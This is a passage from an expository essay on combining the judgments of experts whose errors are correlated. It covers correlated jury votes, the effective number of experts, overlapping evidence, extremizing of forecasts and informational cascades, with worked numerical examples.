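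The leader model is a simple example of this. With p = 0.7 and π = 0.2, the correlation between any two judges is 0.04, however large the group. The majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right, because about 56% of the judges vote correctly even when the leader is wrong. Ladha's formula for the worst pattern would guarantee only an 83% chance that the majority is right.

Positive correlation doesn't necessarily make a majority vote unreliable, but it can mean that adding judges doesn't help or even makes the majority less reliable. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, models equally competent judges whose votes are correlated in pairs, with no further dependence among three or more of them. In this model, adding judges can first lower the majority's reliability and then raise it. His formula gives the following figures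 for judges who are right 75% of the time.

| Judges | Reliability of the majority if independent | Reliability of the majority if ρ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 78.0% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 77.7% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 78.0% |

Adding two judges averages out some individual errors but also adds correlated ones. Going from five judges to seven would raise the majority's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points if the judges were independent, but the loss from correlation grows by 3.6 points, so accuracy falls slightly. Going from seven to nine raises accuracy slightly, because the gain is a little larger than the added loss.

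The fall is tiny, and it is more striking that eight extra judges together add only three percentage points. It is unclear how far the later recovery applies to real panels. Kaniovski assumes that votes have no dependence beyond pairs, which can hold only if the correlation shrinks as the group grows. Eleven judges with a competence of 0.75 could not all have a correlation of 0.22 under this assumption. In the leader model with π = 0.3, by contrast, the majority first improves on a single judge and then gets worse as the panel grows. The effect of enlarging a panel therefore depends on more than competence and average correlation.

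Kaniovski makes this point with a second theorem, which describes another pattern of dependence in which correlation has no effect on how often the majority is right. For three judges with a competence of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2, he calculates that the majority could be right from 70% to 90% of the time. It does worst when mistakes come in twos, because two wrong votes out of three are enough to lose. It does best when a judge errs either alone, which doesn't change the outcome, or together with both of the others, because the third wrong vote adds nothing to a majority that is already wrong.

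Three judges of this competence would have a correct majority 84% of the time if they were fully independent, but it could be anywhere from 81% to 94% if all we know is that each pair's votes are uncorrelated. So someone who has measured only the correlation between pairs of experts cannot calculate how reliable their majority is without assuming something about how larger groups of them err together.

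### Common causes

Knowing why judges err together helps us decide what to assume. *N Angry Men* (Tilley 2014) quotes an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann. In late 2007, a government asks its economic advisers whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from talking to each other. They all consult the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they share a theory that underestimates how likely certain investments are to fail together. Adding more advisers who use the same figures and theory will not make the majority infallible.

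In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann draw such situations as networks of causes. They rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that, roughly, if two things do not influence each other, any correlation between them comes from their common causes and disappears once those causes are fixed. They therefore define the "problem" a group faces as the true answer together with everything that affects more than one judge, such as shared evidence, a common theory or the temperature of the room. If no judge influences another, their opinions will normally be independent given the problem.

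Judges who share no evidence can still have opinions that are dependent given the truth. In one example, two suspects will hold a secret meeting if and only if both leave home at noon, and a different agent watches each of them. Suppose there is in fact no meeting. If the first agent predicts one, his suspect probably left home, so the other suspect probably stayed in, and the second agent probably predicts no meeting.

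Holding the problem fixed usually restores independence, but it undermines the other premise of Condorcet's theorem, that judges are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, imagines a court that hears an innocent defendant cry out "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. Judges may be right in most criminal cases, but they will mostly be wrong in this one. If we consider criminal cases in general, we can assume competence but not independence, because misleading evidence in any one case affects every judge. Dietrich argues that people who defend both premises have usually switched between considering one case and considering cases in general without noticing.

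The onlooker also cannot easily check whether a particular case is misleading. She may see that the evidence points strongly to guilt and predict that nearly every judge will vote to convict. Their competence in this case is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not, but she cannot tell which because she is relying on the judges to determine guilt.

Dietrich and Spiekermann propose a theorem that allows for problems on which the judges are usually wrong. In the simplest version, each judge is right with probability p on easy problems and 1−p on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's reliability approaches the share of problems that are easy. If easy problems are more common than hard ones, a larger group is still more likely to be right than a smaller one, but no group is infallible.

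Suppose the judges are each right 80% of the time on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, and five problems in six are easy. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. Eleven independent judges with that record would have a correct majority 92% of the time, but these eleven have one only about 83% of the time. Adding more judges brings that figure closer to 5/6, or 83.3%, but never above it, so even thousands more would add less than one percentage point.

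These judges have a correlation of 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 in the example with a leader who was followed half the time. But here the majority of a very large group is right 83% of the time rather than 70%, and knowing the structure no longer helps. If 80% vote for A, either A is true and the problem is easy, or B is true and the problem is hard. The count is the same in both cases, so even an onlooker who knows every probability in the model cannot do better than 83%. In the leader example, some judges reached their own view on every question, so an onlooker could tell from the votes when the leader was wrong. That isn't possible when a common cause misleads every judge to the same degree.

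Dietrich and Spiekermann think the prediction of infallible majorities comes from unjustified premises, but they defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable. Their more general theorem lets judges' competence vary from problem to problem. It requires that problems on which judges are right 70% of the time be at least as common as those on which they are right 30% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50%. Discussion before a vote threatens independence in Condorcet's model, but their approach treats it as part of the problem the judges face, and it helps if it makes them more competent.

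Tilley objects that the requirement about matching pairs is implausibly strict. He imagines judges who are always right on 99% of problems and right 49% of the time on the remaining 1%. These judges are very good, but they fail the requirement because they have no problems at 51% to match those at 49%. If they got worse and were always wrong on the difficult 1%, they would pass.

This shows that the theorem covers fewer groups than it first appears to, but not that its requirement is arbitrary. Adding judges lowers the reliability of Tilley's superb group from 99.5% to 99%, because a very large group voting by majority would get all the difficult problems wrong, while a single judge gets nearly half of them right. In the group that is always wrong on those problems, adding judges has no effect.

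Tilley also tries two weaker requirements and finds that neither guarantees that larger groups are more reliable. One is that the problems judges usually get right outnumber those they usually get wrong. If judges are right 60% of the time on six problems in ten and 25% of the time on the other four, going from three judges to five makes the majority about 0.04 percentage points less reliable.

The other requirement is that judges be right more than half the time on average, but a majority can do badly even when they meet it. Suppose judges are right 99% of the time on 49% of problems and 49% of the time on the rest. A single judge is right 73.5% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 49% of the time. On the harder 51% of problems, each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

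## Numerical estimates with correlated errors

A numerical estimate, unlike a yes-or-no answer, can be too high or too low, by a little or a lot. When several people estimate the same quantity, their errors partly cancel in the average. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) worked out how to combine such estimates when their errors are correlated.

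In Winkler's model, each estimate equals the truth plus an error, and the errors are jointly normal. Each expert's error therefore follows a bell curve, here centred on zero, and the correlations between pairs of experts capture all the dependence among them. The best combination is then a weighted average of the estimates. Winkler found that how certain an onlooker can be of this average is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

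### The effective number of experts

Suppose n engineers estimate how many weeks a tunnel will take to dig. They are equally accurate, with errors of variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of n individual variances and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

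The average of n* independent engineers would have variance σ²/n*. The two variances are equal if

n* = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

This is the effective number of experts. As n grows, n* approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Unlimited experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

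Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. At ρ = 0.25, five experts are worth 2.5 independent ones, and another 95 add only 1.4.

Each engineer's error is the sum of a part that all of them share, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the shared part sets the limit. If each engineer is typically off by 10 weeks and ρ is 0.25, the shared part is typically 5 weeks. The average of a hundred engineers' estimates is then typically off by about 5.1 weeks, compared with 1 week if their errors were independent.

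Negative correlations have the opposite effect. Two engineers whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones, because one estimate tends to be too high when the other is too low. Large panels cannot benefit much from this, since the errors of eleven people cannot all have correlations below −0.1 with each other.

### Wrong in the same direction

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explain the result geometrically using Mahalanobis distance, in which a distance counts as short if errors in that direction are often that large.

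Two engineers' estimates can be plotted as one point on a graph, with one estimate on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. If both say 60 weeks and the truth is 50, the point lies 10 weeks too far right and 10 too far up. Independent errors scatter the points around the truth in a round cloud. Positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal, where both estimates are too high or too low by the same amount. This makes it more likely that both engineers would overestimate by 10 weeks, so their agreement on 60 is weaker evidence against 50.

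When each engineer's typical error is 10 weeks, the squared Mahalanobis distance between their point and the truth is 2 if they are independent, 1.33 if ρ is 0.5, and 1 if they always err together. These values equal n* for two experts. More generally, n* is the squared distance when all n experts miss by one typical error in the same direction.

Differences between the experts' estimates reveal only their private errors. Suppose a hundred engineers are each typically off by 10 weeks and ρ is 0.5. Their estimates will typically lie about 7 weeks from their own average. The textbook formula for independent estimates divides this by 10, the square root of a hundred, which implies that the average is typically off by about 0.7 weeks, when it is actually off by about 7. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* warns that ignoring positive correlation can make the stated margin of error much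 too narrow. Estimates that lie close together may come from accurate experts or from experts who share nearly all their errors, and the estimates alone don't show which.

### Unequal and negative weights

If experts differ in accuracy or in their correlations, a simple average is usually not the best way to combine their estimates. An expert of ordinary accuracy can be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same errors as the rest of the panel.

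Ten engineers are each typically off by 10 weeks, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is typically off by 7.4 weeks. They could add Ben, who is typically off by only 8 weeks but shares the panel's common error in full. With the best possible weights, he reduces the combined error to 7.3 weeks. Even if he had no private error, he could not reduce it below 7.1. If they instead add Ana, who is typically off by 10 weeks but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the best possible weights reduce the combined error to 6.0 weeks.

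To get this improvement, the panel has to give Ana 35% of the total weight, more than five times as much as any other member. If it weights all eleven estimates equally, the error is 6.8 weeks. Similarly, when experts fall into clusters, a member of a small cluster may deserve more weight than a member of a large one.

The best weight can even be negative. For two experts, A and B, the weight on B is

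(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Bob's weight is negative whenever ρ is greater than σ_A/σ_B. Suppose Alice is typically off by 10 weeks and Bob by 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Alice says 50 weeks and Bob says 62. Bob's weight is −1/3 and Alice's is 4/3, so the best estimate is 46 weeks, lower than either of theirs. When Alice is 10 weeks too high, Bob is on average 16 weeks too high. Bob's higher estimate therefore suggests that both are too high.

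Adding Bob's estimate here reduces the combined error from 10 weeks to 8.9, just as it would if his errors were unrelated to Alice's. At a correlation of 0.5, his estimate gets zero weight and doesn't help. So a second expert can still help when the correlation is high, provided the onlooker knows exactly how the errors are related.

She rarely does, and Morrison and Schmittlein warn that the formula gives "bizarre results" as the correlation approaches 1. If Bob's errors were always exactly twice Alice's, doubling her estimate and subtracting his would give the true value with certainty (2 × 50 − 62 = 38 weeks), even though both estimates were mediocre.

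In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined predictions of growth in US gross national product from four leading econometric models, whose errors had correlations of at least 0.82. They estimated the weights from the models' recent errors. In one case, the four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and the weights, estimated from only five past errors, ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The combined forecast was −9.0%, and actual growth was 6.8%.

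Even when the supposedly optimal weights were estimated from twenty past errors, a simple average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower, averaged over the eight kinds of forecast in the study. Relying entirely on whichever model had done worst the time before also beat those weights, by 10.6%. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identify the instability of estimated weights as an important reason for such failures.

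Weights calculated as if the four models were independent did almost exactly as well as the simple average. Clemen and Winkler acknowledge that the models were not independent, but the models were about equally accurate, so assuming independence led to nearly equal weights. The same assumption would have made the result seem far more certain than it was, because at a correlation of 0.9 four models are worth less than 1.1 independent ones.

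### What the formula leaves out

The formula for n* doesn't require normal errors, because the variance of an average is calculated the same way for any errors with finite variances. An onlooker does need to assume normal errors to turn that variance into probabilities, and to be sure that no other way of combining the estimates would do better than a weighted average.

For the average of many estimates to be accurate, the experts' errors must average out to zero over many questions. If every engineer underestimates how long tunnels take by 8 weeks on average, the average of a thousand engineers' estimates will also be about 8 weeks too low, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. Correlation measures how errors vary together from one question to the next, so it does not reflect this constant bias.

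If experts are equally accurate, the variance of their simple average depends only on the average correlation between pairs. This average correlation can be used as ρ even when some pairs are more correlated than others. The majority votes Kaniovski studied are harder to analyze because their reliability also depends on how groups of three or more experts err together.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that equal weights are best when all accuracies and correlations are equal. They find that a model with these assumptions almost perfectly describes how the error of an average falls as more US professional forecasters join it. But they show that under certain conditions the fit has to be exact, so a close fit is not evidence that every pair of forecasters is equally correlated.

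Using n* for yes-or-no verdicts can give badly wrong results, for example when a hundred votes with a correlation of 0.25 are treated as four independent votes. The model in which judges sometimes follow a leader shows this. Suppose the leader and the judges are each right 70% of the time.

| Probability of following | Correlation between judges | Largest possible n* | Majority of that many independent judges is right | Majority of a very large group is actually right |
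|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 11 | 92% | 70% |

The formula is slightly too pessimistic in one case and much too optimistic in the other because it measures how precise an average is, while a majority's reliability depends on whether the shared error is big enough to push the vote past 50%.

When experts estimate the probability of an event, averaging their answers can waste information. If two judges start at 50% and conditionally independent evidence takes each of them to 70%, someone who combines their evidence should be at 84%, but the average of their answers is 70%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows more generally that when forecasters make accurate use of different information, any method that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast wastes some of it. For a survey of probabilities, n* can indicate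 how well individual errors average out, but not how far beyond the average the combined estimate should go.

### When the correlation is unknown

An observer with no record of the experts' past errors has to guess ρ. A hundred experts are worth 9.2 independent experts if ρ is 0.1, but only 2.0 if it is 0.5. If she thinks the two values equally likely, her overall variance is the one for ρ = 0.3, because the variance of the experts' average rises linearly with ρ. The hundred experts are then worth 3.3 independent ones, rather than 5.6, the midpoint of 9.2 and 2.0.

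In *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, Levy and Razin consider someone who understands each forecast separately but can only set a limit on how strongly the forecasts depend on each other. She considers every pattern of dependence in which each combination of evidence and truth is between 1/*a* and *a* times as likely as it would be under independence. The correct odds are then within a factor of *a*² of the odds she would calculate under independence.

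If a = 2 and each judge is right 70% of the time, an onlooker who started undecided and sees two judges agree can conclude only that they are between 58% and 96% likely to be right. If ten agree, the probability is above 99.9% whatever pattern of dependence she considers. With enough forecasts, even a person who worries about dependence ends up acting as if she had ignored it. Levy and Razin point out that her belief, though very precise, may be wrong.

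The weak point is the fixed limit. A value of 2 may be reasonable for two judges, but for ten it rules out most of the dependence she ought to worry about. To allow for ten judges who are nearly copies of one another, a would have to be about 50,000. Levy and Razin suggest that forecasters made a similar mistake before the 2016 US presidential election by allowing for too little correlation between polls in different states. Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, calculated that Hillary Clinton, who lost the election, would have had a 99.8% chance of winning if polling errors had been independent across states.

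Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study how well someone can combine experts' probabilities while knowing nothing about where they came from. They judge a method by the most its average squared error can exceed that of someone who has all the experts' evidence and knows how the pieces relate. Always answering 50% keeps this excess at or below 0.25, and they prove that no method can guarantee a smaller excess without further assumptions.

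Their proof uses two experts whose evidence settles the question when combined but is worthless separately. For example, each expert might see one of two playing cards, and the claim is that the cards have different colours. Anyone who saw both cards would know the answer, but each expert says 50% whatever the colours are, so no method of combining their estimates can recover it.

An onlooker can do much better if she knows something about how the experts are related. Suppose one of two experts knows everything the other knows and perhaps more, but she cannot tell which. The best method then guarantees a score of about 0.0225, where lower is better. A simple average guarantees only 0.0625, its score when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer. If the two experts' evidence is instead conditionally independent, a method from Arieli and colleagues guarantees 0.0260.

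But even when experts are conditionally independent, the best score that any method can guarantee goes back towards 0.25 as their number grows, because the onlooker doesn't know what they believed before they saw their evidence. If a hundred such experts all say 60% after starting at 50%, each has found evidence for the claim, and their combined evidence makes it almost certain. If they all started at 70%, each has found evidence against it, and the claim is almost certainly false.

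## Shared evidence and shared starting opinions

Someone who hears a hundred experts say 60% needs to know what their starting opinions were and how much evidence they shared. Even experts who have never spoken to each other may share a starting opinion, much of their evidence, or both.

### One body of evidence

Adding jurors does not help when they all share the same misleading evidence, even though Condorcet's theorem seems to imply that a large enough jury will get any case right. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and that the jurors can't believe it got there without her. Any additional jurors would see the same hair and be misled in the same way.

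Courts show all jurors the same evidence, and most legal systems forbid them to use any other. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth therefore affects the votes only through that shared evidence. The theorem could hold if each juror instead studied the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue, since a larger jury would then have more evidence.

The jury can be wrong because the evidence would mislead even an ideal observer, who draws the best possible conclusion from it, or because the jurors misread the evidence. The model assumes that each juror is more likely than not to vote as the ideal observer would. Misleading evidence then has the same effect as Dietrich and Spiekermann's hard problems, and the majority of a very large jury is right only as often as the evidence is not misleading.

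Unanimity doesn't remove this limit. If n jurors all vote "guilty", the likelihood ratio is

(aR + 1 − a) / ((1 − b)R + b), where R = (p/(1−p))^n

Here a is the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, b is the probability that it points to innocence if she is innocent, and p is each juror's chance of reading it correctly. As the jury grows, the ratio approaches a/(1−b) and never exceeds it.

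Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time, and guilt is 50% likely before the trial. Each juror is then right 74% of the time.

| Unanimous "guilty" votes | Probability of guilt if jurors share the evidence | Probability of guilt if jurors are independent and right 74% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 85% | 89% |
| 3 | 89% | 96% |
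| 5 | 89.9% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 90.0% | over 99.99% |

A court that requires 95% certainty could never convict on this evidence, even if what Dietrich and List call a "ten-million-member jury" voted unanimously. If guilt had been 10% likely before the trial, a unanimous verdict could raise that probability to at most 50%. If a second body of evidence also pointed to guilt, and was equally good and conditionally independent of the first, someone who initially thought guilt was 50% likely could be almost 99% sure.

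In a very large jury, unanimity is no more convincing than an ordinary majority. Jurors who read the evidence correctly 80% of the time should split about 80 to 20, and Dietrich and List show that an onlooker should be 90% confident in the majority's verdict after such a split, the same as after a unanimous vote.

Their ceiling may still be too high for real experts, who may all misread the evidence because they learned the same mistaken theory.

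### Partly overlapping evidence

Most experts share some evidence and have some of their own. Zeckhauser (1968), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considered how to pool such experts' opinions when nobody can tell which observations they have in common. Clemen (1987), in a paper with the same title, worked through examples with normally distributed and yes-or-no data and reported some surprising effects of the dependence between experts.

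Suppose two doctors estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Each averages the results of 100 patients, and 50 of the patients are in both groups. Together the doctors have seen 150 patients, but the average of their estimates is only as precise as an estimate from about 133 patients, because it counts each shared patient twice.

If the doctors saw different numbers of patients, the best weights for their estimates are proportional to how many patients each doctor saw that the other did not, rather than to the total each saw. Suppose Carla saw 100 patients and Dev saw 60, with 50 in common. Carla has 50 patients of her own and Dev has 10, so her estimate should get five times the weight of his. If Carla had seen all of Dev's patients, his estimate should get no weight, even if it were very different from hers. Shared patients alone cannot make a weight negative, since nobody can have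 fewer than zero patients of their own.

Averaging wastes much more in a large group. Suppose a hundred doctors each average the results from 100 patients, of whom 50 are the same for everyone and 50 are the doctor's own. Together they have seen 5,050 patients. The 50 shared patients are 1% of that total but get half the weight in the average of the doctors' estimates. That average is only as precise as an estimate from 198 patients.

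The formula for the effective number of experts also counts these doctors as about two independent experts. That is correct for their average, but it greatly understates what they know together. The doctors have a great deal of further evidence that an onlooker could recover, unlike Dietrich and List's jurors, who had none.

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) try to recover some of it by asking each expert for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. Suppose the drug really lowers blood pressure by 10 points, but the 50 shared patients improved by only 6. The doctors' estimates then average 8. A doctor who says 8 knows that the shared patients improved by 6. She expects the other doctors' own patients to have improved by about 8, so she predicts that the others will say 7 on average.

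The average of 8 is higher than the prediction of 7, so an onlooker can infer that the doctors' own patients did better than the shared ones. The simplest version of the method, the minimal pivot, moves the average away from the prediction by this gap, from 8 to 9. An onlooker who knew that the shared patients were half of each doctor's evidence would move it twice as far, to the true figure of 10.

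Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, two of them on real-world forecasts, and concludes that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the simple average. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a more aggressive correction. All these methods require experts to have some idea of what the others know. If the doctors wrongly thought they shared no patients, they would predict that the others would say 8, and there would be no gap between their own estimates and their predictions to use for a correction.

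### From 10% to 30%

When experts report probabilities, an onlooker can also count their starting opinion twice. Suppose two experts both thought a claim was 10% likely, and each says 30% after looking at some evidence. An onlooker who also started at 10% wants to combine their answers.

She can first work out how strong each expert's evidence was. Each expert's odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, so the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9. If the two experts saw separate, conditionally independent evidence, she should apply both ratios to her starting odds:

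1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49

This is a probability of 62%. If the experts saw the same evidence, she should apply the ratio only once, which gives 30%. If half the strength of each expert's evidence (measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) came from a shared source, the probability is 46%.

If an onlooker multiplies the two experts' odds here without adjustment, as with the two gamblers, the result is 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, or about 16%. The basic rule in Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues' *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016) treats 50% as neutral, so a report of 30% counts as evidence against the claim. Both experts found evidence for the claim, but the combined probability is lower than either of theirs because the rule counts their low starting point twice.

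Easwaran and colleagues offer a correction for people with shared background knowledge. For two experts, it is

combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds ÷ shared starting odds

With the figures above, this again gives odds of 81/49, or 62%. For more experts, the onlooker multiplies all their odds and divides by the starting odds once for each expert after the first. Five experts who each went from 10% to 30% on separate evidence would take her to 99%. The average of their opinions would be 30% for any number of such experts.

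The correction removes the effect of a shared starting opinion, but not of evidence the experts shared later. *Updating on the evidence of others* credits Dietrich with showing that, for opinions about an objective chance such as a coin's bias, the basic rule effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If both people watched the same tosses, the rule counts those tosses twice.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each expert's odds to a power below 1 when the experts are dependent. They imagine two people who each think a claim is 60% likely, compare notes, and both move to 69%. A third person, who is at 80%, then hears from both. If she multiplies all three people's odds, she reaches 95%, but each 69% report already includes the evidence behind the other. If she first raises the odds from each 69% report to the power of one half, she reaches 90%, the same as if she had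 heard the two original opinions. When the shared prior is not 50%, the power should apply to the likelihood ratio behind each report, since the reported odds also include the prior.

Experts with exactly the same evidence can still check each other's reading of it. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same weather data. Each is 75% sure that the data support a 60% chance of rain and otherwise thinks they support a 40% chance, so each forecasts a 55% chance. If they are equally likely to misread the data and their errors are independent, finding that they agree should make them 90% sure of the 60% figure and raise their forecast to 58%.

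Ten meteorologists who agreed in this way would end up at almost exactly 60%, but could go no higher. If someone instead multiplied their odds as if each had seen separate data, ten reports of 55% would become 88%. The 60% limit has the same cause as the limit on Dietrich and List's jury, which is that more readers can only establish what the data support.

### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

People who average many probability forecasts often move the result closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, do this by raising the odds to a power a:

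adjusted odds = (p/(1−p))^a

With a = 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%.

One reason for the adjustment is random error near the ends of the scale. Someone who should say 99% can be at most one percentage point too high, but can be much further too low. These errors pull the average, but not the median, towards 50%.

The other reason is missing information. A forecaster whose own evidence strongly favours a claim may say only 70% because she suspects others know something against it. Her caution is sensible, but if the other forecasters have the information she lacks, the group can be more confident than its typical member. The median, like the average, needs this correction.

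The second reason no longer applies if everyone has the same evidence. Baron and colleagues say that forecasters who know they have all the available information should not moderate their forecasts, so a should be 1. Forecasters who share the same incomplete evidence may still moderate theirs, but combining their forecasts does not supply the missing evidence.

In the simplest case, the right value of a is the number of separate bodies of evidence. If n forecasters start at 50%, see conditionally independent evidence, and all report 70%, the correct combined odds are (7/3)^n, so a equals n. If they all see the same evidence and read it correctly, a is 1.

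Baron and colleagues looked for the best value using data from the first year of a forecasting tournament, in which 1,973 people estimated the chances of events such as elections. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise. Lower error scores in the table are better.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best value of a | Error score before adjustment | Error score after adjustment |
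|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half | Average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert half | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half | Average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The more expert half needed less adjustment, which Baron and colleagues attributed to its members having more of the available information. The less expert half did worse before the adjustment but better after it, possibly because its members' information overlapped less. However, the same questions were used to choose a and to score the result, so this advantage might not hold on new questions.

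The values of a are small for such a large group. The typical forecaster attempted 47 of the tournament's 102 questions, so roughly 900 people attempted each question. If all of them had separate evidence, the best a would be in the hundreds. We would expect a value of 2 or 3 if most of them followed the same news, although overconfidence would also lower a.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average needs extremizing because it does not behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) works out how much extremizing is needed by assuming that forecasters have partly overlapping sources and disagree mainly because they know different things. The amount then depends on how much their information overlaps, which an outsider usually has to estimate from past forecasts.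 *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* makes the related criticism that extremizing introduces a parameter that somebody has to choose.

Extremizing can also move the average in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that an average should move away from the base rate rather than from 50%. For the two experts who went from 10% to 30%, the usual formula with a = 2.5 would lower the average from 30% to 11%, even though both found evidence for the claim and the right answer could be as high as 62%.

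Sometimes the average should become less extreme instead. The method in the same paper made this adjustment in 18% to 73% of cases on several public data sets. It made it much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

### Whether to accept the experts' prior

Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. It is sunny there 80% of the time, and each friend says that Saturday has an 80% chance of sun. If none of them has seen a forecast, they are all repeating the same fact about the climate. Multiplying their odds would make sun 98% likely, but the right answer is still 80%.

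The friends' agreement provides no information specific to Saturday, but their 80% is well founded because it rests on long experience of the local weather. A visitor who knew nothing about the climate would learn a lot from the first friend and nothing more from the other two. Someone who dismissed all three for only stating a shared prior would be discarding her best estimate.

A shared prior can come from old evidence, and the calculation counts it only once, just as it does shared evidence. But experts may also share a prior that has little evidence behind it, such as one they hold out of professional habit. An outsider then has to decide whether to count it at all.

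Suppose she is undecided, at 50%, about the claim that both experts have moved from 10% to 30%. If their original 10% came from good data on similar claims, she should adopt it as her starting point. She then ends up at 30% if the experts moved because of the same evidence, and 62% if their evidence was separate. If the 10% was only a habit, she should keep her own 50% and use just the evidence that moved them, which takes her to 79% if it was the same and 94% if it was separate.

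When two experts both say 30%, her own probability could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 94%. Her odds change by a factor of 9 depending on whether she accepts their prior, but by a factor of only 3.9 depending on whether their evidence was separate. Asking more experts from the same field won't help her check the 10% prior, because they probably started there too. She would have to find out how often similar claims have turned out to be true.

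## Opinions formed one after another

Experts with different training and separate evidence can still give dependent verdicts if they hear what others said first. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper she is reviewing. She can't judge its quality perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to reject it too. If she does, a third referee who learns of both rejections has even more reason to reject it, and may do so whatever he thinks of the paper himself. He is then in an informational cascade, meaning his best choice no longer depends on his own information.

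Nobody in the model is gullible or wants to conform. Everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly, and the group still stops learning.

### Two agreeing judges are enough

Suppose several judges say in turn whether a claim is true, and the claim is 50% likely at the start. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time and, given whether the claim is true, is independent of the others' evidence. Each hears all the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence for and against the claim balances.

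The first judge follows her own evidence, so her yes multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the second judge's evidence also favours yes, he agrees. If it favours no, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. He therefore says yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the claim is true, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is false. These are the same rates as for a judge who copies her on half of all questions. After two yeses, the odds are

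7/3 × 0.85/0.65 = 3.05

If the third judge's evidence favours no, it brings the odds down to 3.05 × 3/7, or 1.31. The claim is still more likely true than false, so she says yes. She would also have said yes if her evidence had favoured yes, so the fourth judge learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the first two judges disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first. But this happens only 21% of the time, and the chance that ten judges give their verdicts without a cascade is 0.04%.

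An unbroken line of yeses therefore gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%, that yes is correct, whether it contains two judges or two thousand. One independent judge gives odds of 7 to 3, so the whole line is worth about 1.3 independent judges. More competent judges make a cascade more reliable, but it is still worth about the same number of independent judges.

| Each judge's evidence is right | Cascade is right | Majority of 11 independent judges is right | Independent judges the line is worth |
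|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 75% | 92% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 86% | 99% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% | 1.2 |

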